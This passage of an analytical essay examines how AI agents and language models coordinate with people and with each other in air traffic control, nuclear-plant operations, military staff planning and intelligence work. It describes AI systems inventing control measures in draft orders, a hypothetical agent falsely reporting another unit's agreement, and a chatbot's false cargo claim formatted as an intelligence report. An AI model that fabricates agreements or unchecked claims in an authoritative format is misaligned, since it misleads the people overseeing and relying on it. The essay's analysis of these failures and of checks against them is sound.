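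Let *s* be the share of misreadings that the checker would make too. Readback catches none of these and 80 percent of the others, so the share of errors left becomes

*m* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

| Misreadings that both copies share | Errors left in 1,000 messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% |
| 25% | 20 | 2% |
| 50% | 30 | 3% |
| 75% | 40 | 4% |
| All | 50 | 5% |

If the copies share half their misreadings, readback removes 20 errors instead of 40. If they share all of them, it removes none, but the extra messages still take time.

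None of the experiments described so far measured *s*. The philosophers who all reached for the same fork suggest that copies of a model often make the same mistake, and in the split maze two copies were less likely to disagree than two different models. But the two copies of Grok 3 in that maze read the same coordinates in different orders, so copies don't always share a misreading. Using a different model as the checker should lower *s*, although models trained on much the same text may share some misreadings.

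Word-for-word readback also has a problem that no value of *s* captures. Pilots repeat instructions over a noisy radio, so an accurate readback is good evidence that they heard the words. Agents usually exchange text that software delivers intact, so repeating a message word for word only confirms that the words arrived, which was hardly in doubt. In the invented maze, South could have repeated "row 1, column b" perfectly and still looked at the bottom row.

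People can make this kind of mistake too. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, where a crew took a message about the order of departures as permission to enter the runway. A crew can repeat every word of such a message correctly and still misunderstand it.

The sender learns more from a readback when the receiver rephrases the instruction or says what it is about to do, because the receiver must first work out what the message means. "I'm checking the second row from the top" would have exposed the maze error, and "I'll wait before the runway" would show a controller how a crew had understood its place in the queue. Similarly, the rule that helped pairs of agents most in the puzzle experiments required each agent to recompute an answer before accepting it.

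### AI at one end of the radio

Deng and colleagues built a program to catch the readback errors that controllers miss. It takes the text of an instruction and the pilot's reply, checks whether they match, explains any mismatch and drafts a correction. A language model compares the purpose and critical details of the two messages. The model also receives examples of similar instructions and the output of a small classifier, which can flag exchanges that fit no familiar type.

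On partly artificial data, the program reached 91.05 percent accuracy in sorting exchanges and corrected 96.63 percent of the faulty readbacks. Because real errors are rare, a monitor with similar accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms. In another invented example, 10 of 1,000 readbacks are wrong, and a monitor correctly classifies 91 percent of both right and wrong readbacks. It would catch about 9 errors and raise about 89 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The program sorts exchanges into several types, so its actual false alarm rate could be higher or lower. According to Deng and colleagues, the earlier HAAWAII project, which monitored traffic in Icelandic airspace, also had to trade missed errors against false alarms.

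The case for the program starts with the abstract's claim that readback problems are linked to about 80 percent of aviation incidents, but the NASA survey behind the figure is about miscommunication in general.

A monitor that works on text also needs accurate transcripts. In *ASTRA*, Chew, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a training simulator for the Singapore air force and found that ready-made speech recognition had word error rates of up to 107.80 percent on Singaporean-accented aviation speech. The rate can exceed 100 percent because invented words count as errors. Their own version, trained mostly on synthetic speech, still had a rate of 23.45 percent. A wrong number in the transcript could cause the monitor to flag a correct readback or miss a wrong one.

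In this simulator, AI plays the pilots and neighbouring controllers a trainee talks to, roles that normally need human staff. The FAA has also developed a simulated pilot that uses speech recognition. In both systems, the simulated speakers talk with a human controller.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), nine language models received the pilot's transmissions from a real flight around San Francisco Bay, one at a time, and wrote the controller's replies. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a selection of replies from 1 to 5. The models scored about 4.1 for using call signs and for brevity but about 2.1 for giving a correct instruction. A human expert who graded 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher on every measure but also scored correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which probably made the two agree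 more.

The most detailed prompt produced the worst results. Models that received it often replied with only "Roger", and because they read their earlier replies before writing the next one, each "Roger" made another more likely. In one run, a model replied this way three times in a row. It should have ended the radar service and given the pilot a frequency for Hayward, the next airport. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it handled the same turn correctly. But the real replies included wind and pressure readings, and models that had seen them began to invent their own.

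Ghazanfari and colleagues took the pilot's lines from a fixed transcript, so nobody could challenge a wrong instruction. A real pilot would have asked for clarification, which might have corrected some of the errors. The models also had no radar picture or live weather, which a controller needs to choose the right instruction, so their low correctness scores don't show how they would do with that information.

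*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two AI controllers on the basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, gives its trainees. Neither was a language model. Hawk followed rules drawn partly from interviews with experts, and Falcon searched for efficient flight paths. Each handled three half-hour simulations while a human instructor watched and wrote a report, and a separate assessor decided the final grades.

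| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety assessment is hard to pass because a controller must keep aircraft apart and also leave them on paths that would stay safe without further instructions. An assessor wrote that Hawk had kept every aircraft separated but had failed six times to ensure that they would stay separated.

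The trial did not include spoken communication. The software sent instructions to the simulated aircraft in a fixed format, and Carvell and colleagues dropped standard phraseology and readback checks from the skills to be assessed. Marc Thomas, who works on the project at NATS, told Aerospace America that a digital controller could help human controllers make decisions in the medium term.

None of these studies has AI agents talking to each other by radio. The tapes show what readback does for people, and the AI studies either have a person at one end of the exchange, use a fixed script or leave speech out. A direct test would have one agent issue clearances to another and count the uncorrected errors with and without readback, first with two copies of one model and then with two different models.

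### Agents in a nuclear plant workroom

An air traffic controller who gets no answer repeats the clearance, but a group chat among agents has no such rule unless somebody adds one. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers a chat that agents share with the operators of a nuclear power plant. One agent follows alarms, another looks up procedures, a third summarises what the operators say, and a fourth challenges weak claims. A coordinator turns their output into short briefings. The agents can read plant data but can't operate anything. The paper draws on research into conversation, teams and automation rather than records of a working system.

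Many of the problems begin with timing. An agent works from a snapshot, the text that the software puts together when it calls the model. If a valve closes while the agent is writing, the agent won't know unless the software interrupts it, so even a well-reasoned answer can be out of date when it appears. Agents can also have different snapshots, so those discussing a procedure may assume that a pump is available while those discussing alarms have established that it isn't.

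When every agent receives every message, several may answer the same question before any of them has seen another's reply. The slower replies may deal with a problem that the operators have already solved. Agents can also keep replying to each other when nothing in the plant has changed, which Hildebrandt calls an echo loop. Besides using computing time, an echo loop makes operators search for the one important message among all the others.

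Agents may also agree too easily. They pick up each other's way of describing a problem and stop disagreeing before anyone has checked the evidence. A coordinator can make this worse by leaving a minority objection out of its summary. An agent that has timed out, or that its provider has slowed down, may still be listed as a member of the room, and the others may take its silence for agreement.

Wording can also give an agent authority it hasn't earned. An agent whose prompt calls it a procedure specialist will tend to sound like one, even when it recommends what the operators should do. Hildebrandt would base authority on the source of a claim, its age and what the agent has permission to do. An agent that has just checked the alarms can speak with authority about what it found, but not about what caused the alarms.

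Here is an invented exchange in which several of these problems occur together.

1. At 10:14:03 the alarm agent reads that pump A is running.
2. At 10:14:40 pump A stops.
3. At 10:15 the shift supervisor asks the room whether the next step can rely on pump A, and the software sends the question to every agent.
4. The procedure agent and the coordinator both answer yes, using the reading from 10:14:03.
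5. The alarm agent sees two confident answers and agrees without reading the pump's status again.
6. The agent whose job is to challenge weak claims has timed out and sends nothing.
7. The coordinator reports that pump A is available and that nobody objected.

### The proposed remedies

Hildebrandt proposes a control for each problem. With directed addressing, the supervisor could ask only the alarm agent, so the others wouldn't answer at the same time. Source rules would require a current plant reading for any claim about the pump, so the procedure agent could quote the procedure but not say whether the pump was running. Each reading would carry its source and time, and the software would warn about old readings or cancel answers based on them.

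Instead of staying silent, an agent with nothing to add should send a pass message and give its reason: it has no update, another agent has answered, the question is outside its role, or the evidence is too thin. The software records the pass without prompting anyone to reply. Under this rule, the reviewing agent in the invented exchange would have sent neither an objection nor a pass, so the coordinator could have reported it missing.

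Other proposals limit how long agents can talk or set the order in which they speak. For a serious event, a script could have them check the signals, compare explanations, and then hold a briefing. Summaries would keep disagreements and open questions. Operators could pause the discussion and ask what had changed since they left instead of reading all of it.

Hildebrandt reports no tests of these remedies. The paper suggests testing them by replaying past events, simulating floods of alarms, delaying data and making some agents time out. Researchers would count stale answers and unsupported claims, and measure how long a returning operator took to catch up.

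The experiments on message rounds indirectly support some of the ideas. Agents that all spoke at once before acting usually still deadlocked, and two agents failed to pair up because neither reported that its plans had changed. But those experiments involved no alarms or operators and didn't test pass messages or warnings about old data.

Some of the remedies could also cause problems. If the supervisor asks the wrong agent, the agent with the information about the pump may never see the question. The alarm agent could pass because it wrongly concludes that nothing has changed. And if the reviewing agent runs on the same model as the agents it checks, it may make the same misreadings, as in the readback calculation.

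Hildebrandt recommends using several agents only for some jobs. A single agent with good tools is usually easier to check and supervise when an operator only needs a simple question answered. Several agents make sense when the work divides naturally, for example when one agent has to watch the alarms while others compare procedures, and when the benefit of dividing the work outweighs the effort of coordinating them.

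## Military staffs that plan with AI

Military headquarters also divide their work among specialists. An intelligence section studies the enemy, an operations section directs the fighting, and a logistics section arranges supplies. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, trace this structure to revolutionary and Napoleonic France. They compare an army without a staff to a children's football game in which everyone runs to the ball.

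To turn the specialists' work into one plan, US Army staffs follow seven steps:

1. Receive the mission from the headquarters above.
2. Analyse it, including what it requires, what the enemy can do and which forces are available.
3. Develop several courses of action, or candidate plans.
4. Play each one out against the enemy's likely reactions.
5. Compare them.
6. Get the commander's approval for one.
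7. Write and issue the order.

A headquarters should use no more than a third of the time available, because the units below it have to plan too.

The operations order has five paragraphs, always in the same sequence: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies, repairs and medical care), and command and signal (who is in charge and how to reach them). Suppose that, the night before an attack, an engineer company joins a brigade it has never worked with. Because its captain and the brigade's planners learned the same format in training, the captain knows to look for the company's task under execution and the radio frequencies under command and signal. The format also makes omissions easier to spot, since an empty heading shows that something was left out.

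An order also contains the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. For example, a brigade might order a company to seize the north bridge by 6 a.m. and explain in the intent that fuel trucks have to cross the river before noon. If the company finds the bridge wrecked, it can't carry out the task, but its captain knows to look for another crossing. The Army calls this way of leading mission command.

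After receiving an order, subordinates tell the commander in their own words what they understand the intent and their tasks to be. Once they have a plan, they explain that too. Like a rephrased radio readback, this can expose a misunderstanding that word-for-word repetition would hide.

### Fourteen students against two

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial of mission analysis, the second step in the Army's planning process, at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did the analysis in the usual way, while two others built AI agents to do it.

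The first agent read the scenario and the relevant Army manuals, and listed tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. The second acted as an intelligence officer and read only the main order, its intelligence annex and the intelligence manuals. The third combined their work into a problem statement, a mission statement and a timeline. The fourth turned the others' work into a briefing without seeing the original documents.

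The fourteen students took about five hours, although the stages the article lists add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The students worked roughly 70 person-hours and the pair worked 4.

The AI briefing scored 60 percent for equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depend on maps and diagrams. The intelligence part scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe a map but not draw one. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student, don't say in their article who gave these scores. A score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the students' work, so an agent could lose marks for work that was better than theirs. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'.

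The AI briefing also lacked some items, such as a risk assessment. Weist and Kepley attribute these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. The briefing agent couldn't have restored the missing items from the original order because it received only what the other agents had written.

The trial compared documents, but a staff also learns from preparing them. After arguing over a problem for five hours, fourteen people know a good deal about it and about what their colleagues think. Jensen and Strohmeyer worry that staffs could lose this benefit by using agents, and they cite the military adage that plans are worthless but planning is priceless. Researchers could test this by changing the scenario after the briefing and seeing which team adapted better.

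### An order drafted from a recorded talk

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe a trial with a full brigade staff. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their lead planner stood at a map wearing a headset and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

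The officers argue that commanders and planners think aloud, correcting themselves as they go, and that some of their intent is lost when someone else writes it up. Drafting directly from the recording removes one of these handoffs.

The brigade produced three orders, each in about 23 hours. It sent its battalions a useful first notice of the mission within an hour of receiving the mission itself. The officers say most brigades are much slower, but the trial had no comparison group, so a good staff may have contributed to the speed along with the tools.

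The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, and to think of awkward questions for planning meetings, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The commander and the planners worked out the courses of action without AI, which the officers consider the right division of labour. The trial therefore can't show how good an AI-made plan would have been.

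The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines (lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement) in the wrong order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Some also contained control measures, such as boundaries or phase lines, that had plausible names but were not in the original order. The staff section heads caught these mistakes, though the officers don't say how many there were.

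The invented names show how an AI draft can undermine the format. A staff officer who doesn't know what belongs under a heading will probably leave it blank or ask. A model that has learned what complete orders look like may fill it with something plausible, which hides the missing information. The page's official look can also make readers trust it, as happened with a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

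### From three pages to twenty

In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Weist describes a two-week exercise at the same college in which 61 students played the staff of a division crossing a river. One officer, a medical specialist with little experience of targeting or reconnaissance, played the corps headquarters above them. An AI system helped by writing the corps' updates, including reports of enemy movements and strike damage.

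The system received its own earlier summaries as reference material. By the third day, it was projecting the enemy's movements and likely objectives five days ahead. The intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from earlier years, when they had rarely exceeded three.

Weist presents the longer summaries as a gain in depth but warns that relying too much on such systems could lead to "voluminous but shallow products". He doesn't report whether the students read all 20 pages or made better decisions because of them. A division staff would probably miss things in 20 pages during a river crossing, as pilots do when they receive long clearances.

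The system can make up a rocket launcher for students to plan against in an exercise, because the scenario is fiction. In a real headquarters, a system that read its own summaries could treat a guess as an established fact two days later.

### Plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has been testing AI on narrower problems in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compares the results with those of people working without the tools.

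DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people came up with three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools came up with ten in roughly eight seconds. The reporter worked out the ratio between the two rates:

(10 plans / 8 s) ÷ (3 plans / 960 s) = 1.25 ÷ 0.003125 = 400

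Other ways of measuring the speedup give smaller figures. The wait for a set of plans fell from 960 seconds to 8, a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, said recommendations came 16 times faster (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*).

Some of the fast plans would not have worked. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Only someone who knows the weapon would notice the mistake. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) nevertheless reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It adds that, in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share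 of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 solutions per problem would be invalid, and an expert would need five hours to check all 300 at one minute each. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager could look at only the top few, but then a good result would depend on the ranking.

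### What "viable" meant

In the autumn of 2025, DASH-3 went from matching weapons and targets to writing whole courses of action. Six companies and one military team built the AI tools, and battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account for the Air Force, reports that the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid.

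Henley doesn't define "viable" or say who judged the plans. The Air Force's call for proposals, posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, gives some idea of the criteria. A course of action had to start from a weapon already matched to a target, add any supporting actions the attack needed, and account for where everyone involved would end up. The Air Force would assess the software on the speed, correctness and completeness of decisions and on ease of use. Ohlund also mentioned risk, fuel, timing and routes. A viable plan was therefore probably one that the forces in the scenario could carry out within these limits, with nothing essential missing. That is a lower standard than requiring a plan to defeat an enemy who reacts or to be the best available.

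Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the comparison also favoured the software in several ways. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, a one-hour limit and about 20 pages of documents to read first. The participants couldn't use their normal classified systems, and one with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The tools got the same documents, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 97 percent is the best tool's result, while the 48 percent covers the human plans in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' scores.

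Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false output presented as fact. But the test's simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The general's example of an error in DASH-2 was about cloud, and the tools may not have had many chances to repeat it in DASH-3.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps that the Air Force team has identified on the way to a plan that units can execute. Suppose, for illustration, that software did every step correctly 97 percent of the time, that errors at different steps were independent, and that nobody caught any. The whole plan would then be right

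0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67

or about two-thirds of the time. People checking the work between steps would raise that figure, at the cost of some of the speed.

The Air Force began linking AI planning tools in May 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes an experiment that chained three tools from different companies. The first identified things of interest, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third wrote courses of action. Another program passed the data between them. A captain said a team could now complete five or six assignments in the time it used to need for one. Ohlund said the early data showed faster decisions, but gave no figures on errors or their spread from one tool to the next.

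### Three designs for a staff

If agents can do so much of the writing, armies may not need staffs organized as they are now. Jensen and Strohmeyer, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed three alternatives. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini score each against three campaigns that China might wage over Taiwan: a blockade, a wave of missile and other strikes, and a landing.

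| Design | Who does what | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section has its own agent; the agents exchange results, and people review them | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | Several groups of agents each write a complete plan, and the commander chooses | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | A small staff works through planning agents; other agents keep correcting the plan as conditions change | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

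In the Networked Staff, the intelligence agent sends its estimate of what the enemy will do straight to the agent that plans artillery fire, which looks for targets and checks the ammunition. A wrong estimate could travel just as quickly unless a human reviewer stopped it. The Relational Staff gives the commander competing plans, but it depends on one person asking good questions, and an enemy could attack or deceive that person. The Adaptive Staff may lose time while its agents wait for updates, and commanders may struggle to find out where a recommendation came from.

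Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff and write that it scored highest in all the scenarios, but in their figures the Relational Staff scored highest for the landing. The Adaptive Staff's three scores also average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The Adaptive Staff would still come first overall with an average of 4.23.

A bigger weakness is that no staff used any of the designs. The researchers gave the models more than 200 texts on military staffs, Chinese doctrine and sociology, had them develop the designs and identify their strengths, and then had them assess the same designs. Three workshops of about ten officers each discussed the output. The differences between the scores are statistically significant, but this shows only that the models scored the designs fairly consistently. The study also claims that smaller staffs produced viable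 options faster than larger ones, but establishing this would require tests with real or simulated staffs.

According to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, by Jensen and Strohmeyer, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the work. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and recommend years of wargames to compare the designs properly.

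### Commanding agents by intent

An officer writing in War on the Rocks argues that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates instead of tools. A commander would learn what each agent can do from its record on specific tasks, give it an intent within those abilities, and then watch how it performs when it is cut off from its commander.

The strongest reason to give an agent a purpose instead of step-by-step instructions is that enemies jam radios and attack data centres. An agent that needs instructions at every step would be useless when it is needed most, but a purpose such as getting the fuel trucks across by noon is still useful after the bridge is gone. The officer also wants units to run their own models, since a supplier could otherwise withdraw the agents or a broken connection could cut them off.

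The officer accepts that the article's analogy is limited, because a person given an order by a commander becomes answerable for carrying it out and an agent does not. The commander therefore has to own all the risk.

The officer's evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 the officer has run dozens of agents that search around the clock for underpriced AI hardware, using six graphics cards and a stack of small computers in a Maryland basement. The agents have kept working within the officer's intent even when the officer was out of reach. This shows that agents can pursue a goal unattended, but a mistake there means a wrong purchase and some lost money.

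The officer also points out that agents' abilities are uneven. In tests by the research group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six and failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Commanders can't safely assume that an agent able to do a harder task can also do an easier one, as they usually do with people.

### Gaps in the intent

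An intent is deliberately short, so it always leaves things out. In the bridge example, the captain finds the bridge wrecked and learns of a ford 3 kilometres downstream, in another company's area. The order doesn't cover using it. A captain would probably radio the brigade, because crossing the boundary unannounced could draw fire from friendly troops. An agent planning the trucks' route might see that the ford serves the intent, send the trucks there and write that the other company has agreed, because finished plans usually include such agreements.

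A reader could not tell from the format that the agent had made up the agreement. The invented control measures in the brigade's drafts were the same sort of error, and agents in the bomb game also often acted on guesses about hand signs.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that mission command rests on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. They fear that agents whose work drifts from the commander's intent would apply force in ways that no longer serve its political purpose. In a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, they saw how people can let such drift pass. A team asked an AI system for a plan early on, and the plan ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, but one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Psychologists use the term automation bias for the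 tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The team nearly lost the game because of the plan, though Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal.

They go further and argue that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. They cite another exercise in which the AI system never mentioned Taiwan to students who were writing a policy on a Chinese cyberattack. The students hadn't thought of Taiwan either, and one exercise is weak evidence for a claim about every model.

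An agent is sometimes right to fill gaps in its orders without asking. Commanders state their intent so that subordinates can act when they can't ask, and a subordinate who radios about everything defeats that purpose. Some teams of agents in the bomb game made this mistake by repeatedly asking for confirmation. An agent needs to recognize which gaps it may fill and report the ones it has filled.

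Commanders could settle part of this in advance. The brigade could let the agent choose any crossing inside the company's area but require it to ask before using one outside, even if the radio was down and the trucks had to wait. Before starting, the agent could also list every assumption in its plan, much as a captain explains a plan to the commander. An entry such as "The other company has agreed to let us use the ford" would stand out as something to check.

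None of these trials measured how often agents ask about missing information. Researchers could remove one item from a complete order and count how often an agent asks about it, states an assumption or makes something up. Testing both trivial and dangerous omissions would show whether agents can tell them apart, and giving the same orders to human officers would provide a comparison.

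## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had taken this false claim from an AI chatbot, then used AI again to format it as a standard intelligence report.

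Staff officers caught the boundaries that AI invented in a brigade's orders before anyone acted on them, but the false report about a Chinese ship got much further. The public knows about it from one CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

### From a question to aircraft in the air

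Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account in detail. The events went roughly like this:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about that intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo.
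4. The analyst had AI turn the findings into a standard report and sent it out.
5. Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped to write it, found the mistake and called the operation off.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

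CNN had more sources for some of these details than for others. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* notes that four sources described the move to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

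CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN, so there is no official account. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that it is unclear which checks the report went through before it circulated, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

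Nobody has published the chatbot's answer either, so it is hard to say what kind of error this was. One source called the error a hallucination. The chatbot may have made up an item that was not on the manifest, which anyone who read the manifest could have caught. Or it may have drawn a bad conclusion from accurate facts, for example about equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. Catching that would take someone who knows the equipment.

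Many outlets carried the story, but they were all repeating CNN, so the wide coverage doesn't make it more certain. Some also changed it. TechRadar's headline refers to "nuclear arms on board", but CNN's sources spoke of components. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes a near attack, but the sources described a boarding. The account is detailed and several people support its main points, but it is still one news organisation's report from anonymous sources.

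### What readers take from an official format

American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains the nine standards. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* says the methods behind them encourage analysts to show their work, guard against their own biases and manage uncertainty. A draft may wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source validation and approval, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. It isn't clear which of these steps applied to the report about the ship.

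An officer who receives a report can't repeat all this work, so the officer sees a familiar layout and assumes that colleagues have done it. That assumption is less safe when a language model fills in the headings, as the brigade's draft orders showed. The model also works in seconds, while the checks take as long as before.

Some invented numbers show what this can do to a format that people trust. Suppose a command receives 100 standard reports a month. Colleagues have checked 90 of them, and 2 percent of those are wrong. Nobody has checked the other 10, and 20 percent of those are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is

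90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.20 = 3.8

or about 4 percent. Now AI makes reports easier to write, and analysts send 100 more without having time to check them:

90 × 0.02 + 110 × 0.20 = 23.8

About 12 percent of the 200 reports are false. All 200 look alike, so a commander who trusts them as much as before is three times as likely, per report, to act on a false one.

This weakness predates AI. *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that the standards can become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise that analysts perform for its own sake. In The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, three former intelligence officers recall human sources whose detailed, confident reports passed review for months, even though the sources had been filling gaps with their own guesses. The officers think AI, like a human source, needs continued questioning and a track record on the specific task, and they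 observe that it gives its answers "the confident authority of a briefing document".

### The record behind a claim

Readers of a report could see which checks were done if each claim came with its provenance, a record of where it came from, when, and who or what checked it. Here is how that might look for an invented ship whose manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used both in ordinary industry and in enriching uranium.

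| Claim | Where it came from | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship is carrying vacuum pumps | Manifest, 3 April | Analyst, against the manifest |
| Such pumps can be used to enrich uranium | Public website, undated | Nobody |
| These pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme | Chatbot's answer, 4 April | Nobody |

The last two columns let a commander see that the only alarming claim is based on a chatbot's answer that nobody has checked. Without those columns, all three claims look equally solid.

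Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence, which sells AI to intelligence agencies, wants five things to accompany a report each time it changes hands. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* lists them as the customer's original question, the background on the sources, the evidence for and against the judgement, the history of that judgement, and a record of human review, including what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. Suitor also points out that when an analyst pastes part of a report into an AI system, the analyst knows what was left out but the reviewer doesn't.

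A language model can fill in a provenance table as easily as any other form, including the column for who checked a claim. The record would have to come from somewhere the model can't write to, such as software that logs which document the analyst opened, or a link to the manifest itself.

### Who trusted the machine

The wargame player who deferred to the AI's plan is a single example of automation bias. Defense One (2026) reports more systematic evidence from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Researchers there found in January that people using language models spent less and less time examining the results or using their own judgement. The users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

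That research covers language model users in general, so it can't show how often trained analysts do the same. CNN's sources thought younger analysts in particular tended to trust these tools too readily, and veteran officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. These are impressions, but they are consistent with an analyst taking a chatbot's answer about a cargo and formatting it right away.

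Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they took a late second look at the report. Until then, commanders were trusting what they took to be a colleague's work, in a format they had good reason to rely on. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped much, because they seem to have had no sign that it had been used.

A record of where each claim came from would be more useful than a label on AI-assisted reports because it shows readers where to look. A label might have made the check happen sooner, but TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department have used GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and readers soon stop noticing a label that appears on almost everything.

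According to officials who spoke to CNN, the military also has no common rules for verifying AI output before acting on it, and different parts of the government use different tools under inconsistent safety standards. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a strategy to give about three million military and civilian personnel access to AI.

### What carries over to AI agents

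In this incident a person used a chatbot. No two programs misread each other's messages, so it doesn't show how agents share out work or agree on a plan. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was an agent. It may have only written an answer from material the analyst pasted in, or it may have done some of what agents do by searching the government's databases itself.

Each person who received the report took its form as evidence that the previous person had done the work. AI agents can make the same mistake, because they routinely send each other messages that look complete. Two of the maze agents, for example, declared the puzzle finished without ever combining their maps. An agent that reads only the final report, as the briefing agent did in the staff college trial, is no more likely to notice a missing check than the commanders were.

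Agents would make one part of this easier to fix. Software between two agents could reject every claim that has no link to a source and make the receiving agent open the source before it continues, a step a busy analyst might skip. The receiving agent could still misread the source, especially if it ran on the same model as the sender. A chain of agents would also give officials fewer chances to take a second look.

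### The school in Minab

At the start of the same war, in February 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an estimated 120 children were killed. Counts of all the dead range from more than 150 to nearly 200.

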